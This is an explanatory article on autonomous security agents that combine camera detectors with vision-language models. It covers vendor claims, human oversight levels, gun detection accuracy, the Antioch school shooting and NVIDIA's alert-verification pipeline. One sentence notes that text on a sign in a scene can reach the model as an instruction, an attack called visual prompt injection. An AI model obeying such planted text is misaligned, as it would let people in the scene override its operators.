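# Autonomous security agents that use computer vision and generative AI: how they work, how they fail and who answers for them

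## What an autonomous security agent is

An autonomous security agent is software that monitors a site's sensors, judges whether there is a threat and carries out a response, with or without a person's approval. Most of the sensors are ones the site already has, such as cameras, badge readers, door contacts and burglar alarms. The response can be a spoken message through a loudspeaker, a locked door, a guard or drone sent to the spot, or a call to the police. Camera systems have flagged movement for years, and newer ones add a generative model that describes in words what seems to be happening in an image. Agents that defend computer networks, such as the Conifers platform in Help Net Security's *Conifers rolls out AI-powered SOC for unified security operations and automated response* (2026), have a similar name but are a different kind of system.

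### What the agents replace

A company that wants its premises watched at night can hire guards, install alarms or have people watch camera feeds. Guards are expensive, and each can only be in one place. Sam Joseph, who runs the security company Hakimo, told VentureBeat that his customers save about $125,000 a year relative to a guard. People watching screens lose concentration. Shikhar Shrestha, the head of a competing company, Ambient.ai, claims in Security Business' *The Machine That Watches Everything* (2026) that organisations with more than 50 cameras have almost nobody watching them live. Both men have a commercial interest in what they say, though Shrestha's claim is easy to believe because one person would struggle to watch 50 feeds at once.

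Many smaller sites buy remote video monitoring as a compromise. Software flags an event on a camera, and an operator in a monitoring centre, which handles alarms from many sites, checks the picture and either dismisses the event or calls guards or police. As Shrestha points out, this works at a car dealership after hours because hardly anything moves there. During the day, customers walking around trigger too many alarms for the software to be useful.

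A burglar alarm needs no attention until it goes off, but nearly all the alarm calls that police receive are false. *False Burglar Alarms* (Sampson, 2002), a guide for American police, puts the share at 94 to 98 percent. Each call takes about 20 minutes, usually for two officers. Police Magazine's *False Burglar Alarms* (2008) reports 36 million alarm calls in 2002, which at that rate would have taken about 24 million officer-hours. The false share can be a little lower in individual cities, such as Austin, Texas, where 28,500 of one year's 31,760 burglar alarm calls were false, or about 90 percent (Associated Press, 2014).

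These figures are old and come from the United States. Police can only count a call as real if they find signs of a break-in when they arrive, and they often arrive late. A former supervisor in Austin's burglary unit told the Associated Press that by the time the department dispatched anyone, the chance of catching a burglar was next to zero. Police have probably recorded some calls as false alarms because the intruder left no trace, but it would take a great many such calls to bring the share of false alarms far below nine in ten.

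The alarm industry disputes the figure on other grounds. In the Security Industry Alarm Coalition's *Exploding the 98% Myth About Burglar Alarms* (2012), the coalition's director objects that 85 percent of the country's alarm systems cause no police call in a given year. That may be true, but it doesn't help a dispatcher judge an alarm that has just come in, for which the 94 to 98 percent is the relevant figure. The objection was aimed at cities that stop sending officers unless someone has first verified that a crime is under way. Hakimo's pitch in VentureBeat rests partly on the same refusal by police, which creates a market for systems that can look at the scene and verify the alarm.

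Most false alarms are set off by people who are allowed to be there. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites a British study in which user error caused about half of all activations, and lists bad installation, weather, line faults and mistakes at monitoring centres as other causes. Commercial sites do worse than homes because more people switch the alarm on and off. In many of these cases the sensor has worked as designed. A door contact detects that a door has opened, but it can't distinguish the night cleaner from a thief. A camera whose footage is analysed by a model might be able to, and Hakimo advertises 90 percent fewer false and irrelevant alerts on that basis.

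### Five terms for right and wrong alarms

A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm raised when there is no threat. A miss, or false negative, is a real threat that raises no alarm. Precision is the share of alarms raised by real threats. In Austin, 3,260 of 31,760 alarm calls were not false, so the precision of the city's burglar alarms was about 10 percent. Recall is the share of real threats that raise an alarm. The Austin numbers are not enough to calculate it, because a log of alarm calls leaves out break-ins in which a site's alarm stayed silent.

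The fifth term is the base rate, the share of observed events that are real threats. For a door contact, the events are openings of the door, and perhaps one in many thousands is a burglary. For a camera, the events are all the people, cars, cats and shadows that pass in front of it.

Higher precision usually means lower recall. Most systems score each event and raise an alarm, or act, only when the score passes a threshold. If the operator raises the threshold, the system gives fewer false alarms but usually misses more real incidents.

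### From the camera to the log

Suppose a company has 500 cameras across its sites, one of which is a fenced car lot, closed for the night. At 2 a.m. someone climbs the fence. The hour is realistic, since more than half of all incidents in *Hakimo Wrapped 2025* (Security Today, 2026), Hakimo's own review of its year, fell between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. The climber may be a car thief, a salesman who left his house keys in the office, or a teenager taking a short cut. Nobody is watching the lot's camera. An agent handles the incident in six stages.

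1. Sensing. The camera on the fence sends its pictures to the software, as do the other 499, along with signals from door contacts and badge readers.
2. Detecting. A detector, which is a vision model that marks objects of fixed classes in an image and gives each a score, marks a person at the top of the fence. If the score is above the threshold, the event goes on to the next stage.
3. Interpreting. A vision-language model (VLM), a generative model that takes images and text and answers in text, receives the pictures with a question about them. Its answer might be that a person is climbing into a closed car lot.
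4. Choosing. The software compares this answer with the response procedure, the site's written rules on what to do about each kind of event. The rules might call for a warning first and a guard if the person stays.
5. Acting. The agent carries out the step, here a speaker warning, which is a spoken message to the person on site through a loudspeaker (the trade calls it a talk-down).
6. Logging. The system stores the pictures, the models' output, the step taken and the time, so that someone can reconstruct the night afterwards.

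The agent then starts again with new pictures, because the climber has now either run off or walked on towards the cars. Not every product has exactly these parts. A single VLM can do both the detecting and the interpreting, and *Agentic Physical Security*, Ambient.ai's account of its platform, describes a loop of four steps (see, think, assess, act) with no separate step for the record. The order still matters, because an early error affects the later steps. If the detector mistakes the climber for a shadow, the agent never uses the response procedure, however well written it is.

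### In, on or out of the loop

An agent can be called "autonomous" with any of three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. At the car lot, the loudspeaker sounds only after an operator at the monitoring centre looks at the picture and presses a button. With a human on the loop, the loudspeaker sounds without approval, but the operator is watching and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved before the agent acts, though the lot's manager may read about it in the log the next morning.

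These degrees apply to single actions, and one product can mix them. Software could sensibly play a warning on its own but keep a person in the loop for a call to the police, since a needless warning does little harm and a needless police visit can do a lot. *Human and Tech Collaboration*, from ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, proposes a similar division, in which software handles the 90 percent of situations that follow a known pattern and people keep the exceptions, the ethical judgements and the final accountability. The difficulty is that the software must then recognise the exceptions.

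Sellers use the terms loosely. On its home page, Hakimo applies the label "Human-in-the-Loop" to operators who handle critical threats, but it also promises that the AI delivers instant talk-downs. By the definitions here, a human is at best on the loop for an instant talk-down, not in it.

### Hakimo's AI Operator

Joseph and Sagar Honnungar founded Hakimo in 2020, and the company launched AI Operator in March 2025. According to the announcement in SecurityInfoWatch, *Hakimo secures $10.5M to transform physical security with human-like autonomous security agent*, the product can detect any anomaly or potential threat "that can be described in words". A customer worried about people climbing the fence can therefore write that down, whereas an older system would have offered a fixed list of events. Joseph told VentureBeat that anyone should eventually be able to connect a camera and say "look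 out for X and do Y when you see X happening". AI Operator also issues warnings over speakers and follows the site's response procedures, with people stepping in "only when necessary".

Two of the company's own stories illustrate what "necessary" means. In Hakimo's *Catch of the Week*, someone got into a parked vehicle on a dealership lot, AI Operator flagged it and an automatic warning went out. The person did not react, so a manual warning followed. In the other story, which Joseph told VentureBeat, the system noticed somebody collapsing on a site at night and alerted Hakimo's operators, who called the emergency services. The software responded first in both cases, and people took over when the warning failed or a life was at stake. Companies choose successes for such stories, so these two show how Hakimo intends the system to work but are weak evidence of how often it does.

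By 2026 the wording had become bolder. In the late November 2026 version of its *AI Operator* page, Hakimo says the product verifies, resolves and escalates incidents "autonomously", a word already in the May version. Hakimo has since added a set of questions and answers, and in one of them it denies that the product replaces guards. The same page advertises $125,000 in annual savings "with fewer on-site guards". Customers can partly choose the degree of autonomy, because Hakimo also sells a staffed service, *AI Watches Everything. Human Makes The Call*, in which a trained operator assesses each threat that the software flags.

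### Ambient.ai's platform

Ambient.ai, which Shrestha and Vikesh Khanna founded in 2017, sells mainly to large enterprises. Its platform runs on its own VLM, Pulsar, which Barra (2025) presented in *Introducing Ambient Pulsar* that November. Pulsar runs on computers at the customer's site and, according to the company, tracks events over time, so it can tell a person who badged in at a door from one who followed someone else through. *Agentic Physical Security* sets out five stages that a customer can adopt: monitoring, investigations, door alarms, threat detection and response. In the last stage, the software starts containment, escalation and live speaker warnings "at machine speed, with human oversight at every step".

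It is hard for a system to fully satisfy both halves of that phrase. A system that needs an operator to approve each step can respond only as fast as the operator, while one that responds at machine speed leaves the operator watching, on the loop rather than in it. The page is unclear about which is meant, but Shrestha's remarks in Security Business suggest the second arrangement, or one with even less human oversight. At a small site, he said, "you don't really need a human to look at the analytic and verify it". He is aiming for an operation that is 80 percent automated and 20 percent human.

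The company's later announcements give people a larger role. In August 2026 *Ambient.ai Introduces New Agentic Physical Security Capabilities for Monitoring and Investigations* announced an agent that watches every camera and shows operators the most relevant event once every 60 seconds. In October, when Allegion Ventures (2026) announced a new investment in the company, Shrestha promised agents that act in real time "with human-in-the-loop control". Perhaps the promise applies to large customers with a control room and the June remark applies to small customers without one. If so, "human oversight at every step" describes only one way of installing the product.

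### How far apart the two claims are

Hakimo claims more autonomy than Ambient.ai once the system has decided that an event is a threat. Hakimo lets its software speak to the intruder and brings people in when that fails, while Ambient.ai promises human oversight throughout. Before that point the two are nearly the same, because both let software dismiss alarms without human review. Hakimo says that its AI Operator resolves nuisance alarms automatically, so that only real threats reach the security staff, and Ambient.ai offers to "validate or clear every alarm autonomously".

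Dismissing an alarm is also an action, and a wrong dismissal is a miss. A miss is harder to notice than a false alarm, because someone hears a needless warning. Suppose the agent at the car lot classifies the climber as a nuisance alarm. Whichever of the two products the company has bought, the operators see nothing to approve or stop, and they don't learn of the mistake until someone finds cars missing in the morning.

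## Detecting people, objects and weapons in camera images

The agent at the car lot can fail by wrongly dismissing a detection of the climber, or because the detector never marked the climber. People are fairly easy to detect, but handguns are harder because they are small and their owners usually keep them hidden.

### From video to alarm

Video is a series of still pictures, or frames, and a detector usually works on one frame at a time. Processing more frames per second takes more computing power, so the software has to sample the video. Omnilert, an American company that sells gun detection for existing cameras, says one ordinary graphics card can handle 55 high-definition cameras at 15 frames a second. A computer that falls behind has to skip frames. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes an open-source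 system that discards incoming frames when it is overloaded, so that its results stay recent.

The software then shrinks each frame to the size the detector accepts. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) uses a version of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, that converts every frame to 640 by 640 pixels. It lays three grids over the image, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, to find objects of different sizes. For each cell, the model predicts boxes that may contain an object. Each box has a position, width, height and confidence score, and the model also gives a probability for each class it was trained to detect. A detector whose only class is "handgun" will therefore not mark a crowbar, even in a clear image.

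Neighbouring cells often produce boxes around the same object. The software removes these duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score and deleting any other box that overlaps it too much, a step called non-maximum suppression. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 600 pixels and cover 1,000 in total, so their IoU is 0.6. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the box with the lower score. The same rule can delete the box around a real person who is standing close behind another.

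A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next. If a box in the new frame overlaps strongly with one in the previous frame, the tracker treats them as the same object, so the software counts the climber once instead of 15 times a second. Tracking also lets the software combine evidence from several frames. Dumitru and Spînu tracked number plates and combined the readings from different frames by a vote that gave more weight to the more confident readings. The share of plates that the system read exactly right rose from 66.7 to 81.8 percent.

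Many systems raise an alarm only after a detection in several frames. The fire detector in the same study gave false alarms for clouds, steam and grey surfaces. A series of filters and confirmation over several frames together cut its false-alarm rate from 52 to 4 percent. That result is for fire and smoke and may not hold for weapons. The system also waits a set time before it repeats an alarm about the same subject on the same camera, but a knife and a pistol still produce separate alarms.

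Requiring several positive frames in a row before raising an alarm makes a system miss more guns, especially at low frame rates. Suppose a detector marks a visible gun in half of all frames, the system requires three positive frames in a row, and the gun is visible for one second. At 15 frames a second, the chance of an alarm is about 68 percent. At 3 frames a second, it is 12.5 percent, because the camera captures only three frames and all of them have to be positive.

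This calculation treats the frames as independent, but successive frames look nearly the same. A detector that misses a half-hidden gun in one frame will probably miss it in the next, and one that mistakes an umbrella for a rifle will probably do so again. Confirmation across frames is therefore good at removing errors that come and go between frames, but much worse at removing false alarms caused by objects that look like guns.

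Another way to filter detections is to check whether there is a person to link the gun to. The system in *Concealed Weapon Detection Using Thermal Cameras* (Muñoz, Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues, 2025) raises a full alarm only after linking a suspected handgun to a detected person. If it detects a gun but no person, it sends only a precautionary alert.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a detector scores 100 images of people holding handguns and 100 images of people holding phones, umbrellas or tools. The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

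| Threshold | Guns found | Guns missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 30 | 96% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 12 | 90% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 78 | 22 | 4 | 78% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50% | 98% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 avoids eight false alarms but causes twelve more misses. The better choice depends on what the alarm sets off. A site that only plays a speaker warning can use a lower threshold than one that calls armed police. The precision column also depends on the even mix of images. At a real site, where almost nobody is holding a gun, precision would be far lower at every threshold.

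Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting average precision (AP). They move the threshold through its whole range, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, so a perfect detector scores 1, or 100 on a percentage scale. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over several classes. Many studies count a box as correct if its IoU with a box drawn by a person is at least 0.5. A buyer needs to know the recall and the number of false alarms at the threshold the product uses, because an AP or mAP of 0.92 does not mean that the detector finds 92 percent of guns.

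### How many pixels a handgun gets

A handgun is about 20 cm long. If a camera's view is 10 m wide where the gunman stands, the gun takes up 2 percent of the image's width, or about 38 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. After the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide for the detector, the gun is about 13 pixels long. If the image keeps its proportions, this removes eight-ninths of the gun's pixels.

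Thirteen pixels is less than two cells of YOLO's finest grid. A barrel 3 cm thick is about 2 pixels across, and a 15 cm phone held sideways is about 10 pixels long, so the shapes that distinguish a gun from a phone are mostly lost. The gunman's hand also hides part of the gun. Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *CCTV-Gun* that in many images from crime scenes only the barrel is visible, as a thin rectangle.

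Measurements are consistent with the arithmetic. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) reports that a standard detector's average recall was much lower for small objects (0.214) than for medium ones (0.551). "Small" usually means less than 32 by 32 pixels, so our 13-pixel handgun counts as small. These averages also penalise boxes that fit loosely, so they are lower than the share of guns found.

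Yellapragada and colleagues tested five detectors on images of a staged attack that are similar to the example. The frames were 1,920 pixels wide, and the handguns averaged 47 pixels. The best detector had an AP of 48.9 for handguns, while all five scored at least 80 for people. On another staged set, where the average handgun fills about twice as much of the frame, handgun scores ranged from 87 to 92. Size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the first set also contained knives, shotguns and fire extinguishers that a detector could confuse with handguns.

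If a site narrows the camera's view from 10 m wide to 3 m, the same gun covers more pixels (128, or 43 after resizing), but the site then needs more cameras to watch the same area. The software can also cut each frame into six overlapping tiles and run the detector on each at full resolution, which takes roughly six times the computing power.

### From test images to real footage

Weapon detectors have recently scored high on test images. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) reports an mAP of 0.919 for guns and 0.785 for knives, and Dumitru and Spînu report 0.947 for weapons of all kinds. *City Sentinel* (2026), a paper on a surveillance system for several kinds of threat, puts earlier weapon detectors at 85 to 93 percent. These results come from image collections that researchers assembled for the purpose. *City Sentinel* notes that performance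 on live, unconstrained roadside video "remains relatively understudied".

Video classifiers detect guns less accurately in real footage than in staged footage. Das and colleagues tested six existing classifiers, which decide whether a clip contains a gun without marking where it is, on clips staged by actors and on 100 surveillance clips from UCF-Crime, a public collection of real incidents. The best classifier correctly classified 95 percent of the staged clips and 85 percent of the real ones. The researchers' own method, which they trained on more than 10,000 pictures of guns, reached 100 percent on the staged clips and 92 percent on the real ones. It flagged 96 percent of the real clips that contained guns (its recall), but about one in nine of the real clips it flagged had no gun in them (a precision of 89 percent).

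Even the 92 percent figure is probably too high. It comes from the best of nine versions of the method, and the others scored between 66 and 90 percent on the same clips. Half of the 100 clips were used for training, which left so few for the test that each counted for at least two percentage points. The training and test clips also came from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would work in a building whose cameras it has never been trained on.

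Yellapragada and colleagues measured how training on staged footage affects handgun detection in real crimes, using 1,616 frames from robberies and shootings. Detectors trained on part of this footage had an average precision (AP) of 43 to 57 for handguns in the rest, while detectors trained only on staged footage scored between 4 and 12. A company that trains its model on actors in its own offices could therefore see excellent results in testing and very poor ones at a customer's site.

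These detectors date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones may lose less accuracy when the scene changes, but they are unlikely to lose none. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested current detectors on images of landmines and found that all of them lost accuracy under changed conditions, though some designs lost much less than others. Detecting landmines in a field is a different problem from detecting guns in a corridor, but several of the detectors tested belong to the same YOLO family that weapon researchers use.

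Intruders are easier to detect than guns because they are bigger. In the real crime footage, the average person measured 79 pixels and the average handgun 16. Older intrusion systems compared successive frames and flagged any change. *Dual Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection and Unsupervised Segmentation*, a study of railway perimeters, says one such system was sensitive to changes in the environment and raised many false alarms, and that its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. A modern detector detects people rather than changes, so a waving branch is less likely to set it off.

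Detectors still find people less reliably in scenes unlike their training footage. In *CCTV-Gun*, AP for people on the real crime footage was 87 to 90 when the detectors had trained on similar footage and 16 to 64 when they had trained only on staged scenes. Conditions at the car lot at 2 a.m. add to the difficulty. Das and colleagues say their gun classifier may do worse in poor lighting, low-quality video, rain and storms, and the same may well be true of person detectors.

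None of this gives a recall or a false-alarm rate for a working site. A false-alarm rate is useful to a monitoring centre when it counts false alarms per camera per day, which cannot be calculated from precision on a hundred chosen clips. Recall is even harder to establish because, as with Austin's burglar alarms, no log records the events a system misses.

The criminologist Beidi Dong and a co-author similarly stressed in *Security Journal* in 2024 that there was little or no empirical evidence that AI systems had prevented shootings in real settings such as schools. They argued for drawing on several disciplines. Dong later said in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

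Official work since then has not filled the gap. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems, four of which were using AI to look for weapons in camera video. It found no definitive research showing that weapon detection systems of any kind reduce incidents, and said that alerts for harmless objects "are not uncommon". This interim report didn't test accuracy. The Center left its evaluation of the technology to a final report due by December 2026.

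### The Antioch High School shooting

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. According to Undark, he fired 10 shots in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another, before he shot himself. The school was running Omnilert's gun detection, which raised no alarm for his pistol.

The school district and Omnilert have given different explanations for why the software missed the gun. Sean Braisted, a district spokesman, said that the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to a lawsuit quoted in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Dave Fraser, Omnilert's chief executive, told Gizmodo in *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* that the weapon was not visible and that this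 was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized". The company said in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High school shooting* that the district had installed the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria was pointing at a different part of the room.

If the gun was in the picture but too far away, the model failed to detect it because it appeared too small, like the 13-pixel handgun. If no camera running the software had the gun in view, the failure was one of coverage. Better training or a lower threshold might help with the first problem, but only more cameras, different angles or more software licences could fix the second.

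Omnilert's account is probably right, although the company was being sued when it gave the detailed version and had a strong reason to blame the placement of the cameras. Its claim about the camera's direction is specific, and the district could use the footage to refute it if it were false. Braisted's statement to CNN about the gunman's "position and location relative to our cameras", quoted in Musa, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, is also compatible with Omnilert's account. After the shooting, the district added Omnilert's software to more cameras, which makes most sense if coverage was at least part of the problem.

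The company also points out that the cafeteria camera later detected guns in police officers' hands. This is good evidence that the software was working, but the officers may have been closer to the camera, so it doesn't prove that the software would have detected a student's pistol across the room.

Full coverage might not have changed much that day. Omnilert believes the gun was hidden until the student entered the cafeteria. Fraser told CNN that in most cases the emergency response begins less than 20 seconds after a detection, and all the shots at Antioch came within 17 seconds. Omnilert advertises a best case of about five seconds. A response that fast could have locked some doors or warned other classrooms before the shooting ended, but it would not have brought a police officer into the cafeteria in time.

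Recall figures in the research measure the share of guns in the test images that a detector recognises. They leave out coverage, the share of guns that appear on cameras running the software, so a site's recall is the detector's recall multiplied by its coverage. Suppose a quarter of a school's cameras run the software, guns appear equally often in front of every camera, and the detector recognises 90 percent of the guns in the images it receives. The school's recall is then 22.5 percent for visible guns, and lower if hidden guns count. In practice, some corridors matter more than others, so a careful choice of cameras would improve on this.

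The Maryland Center for School Safety found that school systems typically run gun detection on only some of a school's cameras, and that licences cost $100 to $300 per camera per year. In CBS Colorado's *27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns*, a district says that it will use the software only on outdoor cameras, such as those covering car parks and athletic fields. Even with a perfect model, that system would not detect a gun that a student first takes out indoors.

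### Real guns that the software has found

These systems do detect real weapons. The detection of police officers' guns at Antioch is one of the better-documented examples, because both the district and the company reported it. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, has staff check detections before it alerts clients. On 30 November 2023 it alerted police in Hobbs, New Mexico, to people shooting clay targets dangerously close to a street. The account in SecurityInformed is in effect the company's own, but outsiders can check its claim that officers detained the group and filed criminal charges against one of them. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a school district whose system identified six real firearms.

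The totals that companies publish are harder to interpret. In January, ZeroEyes (2026) announced more than 1,000 "verified alerts of confirmed gun detections" since 2023, under a headline about real-world firearms. A company spokesperson told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". If both totals count the same detections, an unknown share were of toys or replicas.

In KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*, a ZeroEyes executive said the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts during the calendar year, of which more than 160, or about 4 percent, led police to apprehend someone. An apprehension is not always an arrest. Some of the other alerts may have been for real guns carried lawfully, but the company's figures don't separate those from toys and errors. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after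 AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes has released little public data on its accuracy.

FOX 13 Seattle's *AI software designed by Navy SEALs aims to spot guns* reports that the school district in Camas, Washington, had used ZeroEyes inside all its buildings for three years, and that only toy and prop guns had triggered it, including during a school play. Mistaking the clarinet in Florida for a gun was a plain error, but a good prop is shaped like a gun, so a detector that flags one is doing what it was trained to do. To tell a play from an attack, the software must also analyze the stage, costumes and audience.

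## Interpreting a scene with a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) can take the stage, the costumes and the audience into account because it answers a question about the whole picture instead of searching for fixed classes. At the car lot, the detector has marked a person at the top of the fence. The VLM must determine whether that person is climbing in and answer in a form the rest of the system can use.

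### From frames to an answer

Most VLMs join a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers, to a language model, which produces text. LLaVA-1.5, one of four open models that Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues tested in *VESSI* (2026), is a simple example. Its encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 24 rows of 24 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and computes a list of numbers for each of the 576 squares. A small network then converts each list into the format that the language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model receives these 576 image tokens alongside the tokens of the written question.

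The language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, adds one token (usually the most probable) to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Each step uses the image tokens, the question and the text generated so far. Words on a sign in the scene also reach the model through the image tokens, so it may treat them as an instruction, which makes an attack called visual prompt injection possible.

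Small objects lose even more detail here than in a detector. The handgun that was 38 pixels long in a full frame shrinks to about 7 pixels, half the side of one square, when the frame is 336 pixels wide. The climber, if he is 1.7 m tall, is about four squares high. DeepSeek-VL, another of the four models, accepts images up to 1,024 pixels wide, in which the gun would be about 20 pixels long.

For video, the software gives the model several frames in order. The model can process only a limited number of tokens, so it can cover a long stretch of video coarsely or a short one in detail. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Cameras*, sampled two frames a second and allowed at most 448 frames and 14,336 video tokens. A clip that used all 448 frames would last nearly four minutes and average 32 tokens per frame. A ten-second clip has only 20 frames, so each could have about 700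 tokens.

### A prompt for the fence climber

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a design for this stage. In NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Microservice*, the customer writes a prompt for each kind of alert. One part gives the model its role and the definitions it should use. The other asks the question, with blanks that the software fills in from the alert, such as the camera's location. On that pattern, a prompt for the car lot might read:

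> You review security clips from a car lot that is closed for the night. An intrusion means a person climbs over, cuts or crawls under the fence, or is already inside it. A person who walks past outside the fence is not an intrusion. Which description best fits this clip from {place.name}? (A) Intrusion. (B) No intrusion. Give your reasoning, then the letter.

The service expects the reasoning and the letter inside separate pairs of tags, so that ordinary software can pull them apart. It adds both to the alert's record, which for the climber might look like this in shortened form:

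```json
{
  "sensorId": "north_fence_2",
  "timestamp": "2026-07-14T07:00:04Z",
  "end": "2026-07-14T07:00:14Z",
  "category": "fence_intrusion",
  "info": {
    "verification_response_code": "200",
    "reasoning": "A person climbs the fence from the street side and drops into the lot.",
    "verdict": "confirmed"
  }
}
```

The code 200 means only that the request went through, not that the answer is right. The verdict can also be "rejected", or "unverified" if something went wrong. A site should probably treat an unverified alert as live, because a model crash doesn't show that the fence is clear.

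The times are in UTC, as in NVIDIA's sample, so 2 a.m. in summer at a lot in Nashville appears as 7 a.m. If the prompt listed the opening hours and left the model to work out whether the lot was open, the model could dismiss the climber as an early customer. It is safer to have ordinary software check the clock and use this prompt only at night. No wording can help the model recognise the salesman who left his house keys in the office, because he meets the definition of an intruder and nothing in the picture shows that he works there.

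The verdict also leaves out how close the decision was. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.56 for one clip and 0.94 for another, it answers "yes" to both, and a system that keeps only the answers cannot rank the second clip above the first. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, measured the loss with four open models on UCF-Crime, the collection of real incidents also used to test gun classifiers. With the model, clip and prompt held fixed and false positives limited to 1 percent, recall was 1 percent using the yes-or-no answers and 16 percent using the probabilities behind them.

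Sixteen percent is still poor, but probabilities at least let the operator adjust the threshold. Asking the model to rate its own suspicion is a weaker substitute. When Song and Lee offered a scale from 0.0 to 9.0 with 91 possible ratings, the models used only 13 or 14 of them on average. NVIDIA's standard record holds only the verdict and the reasoning, so a customer who wants the probabilities has to choose a model that provides them.

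### Why the detector goes first

If the company with 500 cameras sent the VLM one frame a second from each, the model would have to process 43.2 million frames a day. Cavasin and colleagues timed their four models on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, and found that answering one question about one frame took between 90 and 350 milliseconds. Qwen2.5-VL, the most selective of the four, took about 145. At that speed, asking a single question about every frame, such as whether anyone is fighting, would require 73 such cards, drawing about 16 kilowatts around the clock. Asking a separate question about burglary would double the hardware and power needed. Processing frames in batches would reduce both, though probably not enough for most sites.

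NVIDIA's *Alert Verification* runs a detector before the vision-language model (VLM). The default detector is Grounding DINO, which takes the classes to detect as text; the preset is "person", with a threshold of 0.5. A tracker and a set of rules turn the detections into candidate alerts, for instance when a person enters a restricted area. The service uses the VLM only for these candidates. It fetches the recorded clip, ten seconds long by default, and passes five frames from it to the VLM with the prompt for that kind of alert.

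If the rules produce 2,000 candidate clips a day across the 500 cameras (an invented but plausible number), the VLM processes 10,000 frames instead of 43.2 million. At half a second per clip, the delay NVIDIA assumes in one of its sizing examples, processing a day's clips takes about 17 minutes.

The detector also needs graphics hardware. NVIDIA tested Grounding DINO on up to four cameras at 30 frames a second on one professional graphics card. At that frame rate, a company with 500 cameras would need 125 cards. At one frame a second, it would need five, assuming the same throughput per card. NVIDIA also offers a lighter detector, but it can only find classes in a fixed list.

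The delay averages half a second, but NVIDIA warns that the backlog and delay can grow drastically when the detector raises alerts faster than the VLM can check them. If wind sets off 120 cameras at once and the VLM checks the clips one at a time, the climber's clip could wait a minute. On a machine with one graphics card, the extra VLM work can also slow the detector. Dropping redundant video tokens helps a little. In NVIDIA's own test on warehouse footage, it cut the VLM's delay by about 20 percent and its accuracy by about 1 percent.

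This design can remove false alarms but can't recover events that the detector and rules missed. If they pick up 95 of 100 climbers and the VLM confirms 80 percent of those, the system finds 76. NVIDIA offers a second design, in which the VLM continuously checks short segments of video from every camera. It can catch events that nobody wrote a detector rule for, but it needs far more computing power, so a site might reserve it for a few important cameras.

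NVIDIA's Esther Lee, in *Nemotron Labs*, recommends adding a VLM to an existing detector rather than replacing it, and says that the company Linker Vision reduces false positives in city alerts this way. NVIDIA's *How to Build an Autonomous Video Analytics Agent for Live Camera Feeds* claims that checking alerts before any automated response starts gives "high accuracy in critical environments". Neither source gives an error rate, and NVIDIA sells the hardware these systems run on.

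### Threats that nobody trained a class for

The main attraction of language, and the one Hakimo advertises, is that a customer can describe a new threat, such as a person forcing a door with a crowbar, instead of collecting thousands of pictures of it.

A model's ability to spot anomalies depends heavily on how the prompt describes them. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite clips of one to three seconds from two collections of surveillance video, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. They used 13 different prompts to ask whether each clip contained anomalous human behaviour. When the prompt defined an anomaly only in general terms, such as unexpected or unsafe behaviour, the model flagged between 1 and 18 percent of the anomalous clips. The clips it flagged were usually anomalous, but it labelled nearly all clips normal.

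The researchers then added a list of the anomalies in each collection, such as fighting and theft. With the best wording, recall rose to 53 percent on ShanghaiTech, at a precision of 81 percent, and to 34 percent on CHAD, at a precision of 90 percent. These are best cases, because the list came from the people who had labelled the videos, whereas a site manager has to guess which anomalies will occur. A model told only to report "anything suspicious" is likely to miss most anomalies, at least if it is as small as this one.

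Prompts with the same meaning can give very different results. Yao and colleagues had ChatGPT write long, medium and short versions of the question. On three-second clips from ShanghaiTech, with the same list of anomalies attached to the prompt, recall was 53 percent for the medium version and 9 percent for the long one. Cavasin and colleagues had a similar problem with LLaVA. When they asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime in question, the model answered "uncertain" for 80 percent of the frames, and their software counted those answers as no alert.

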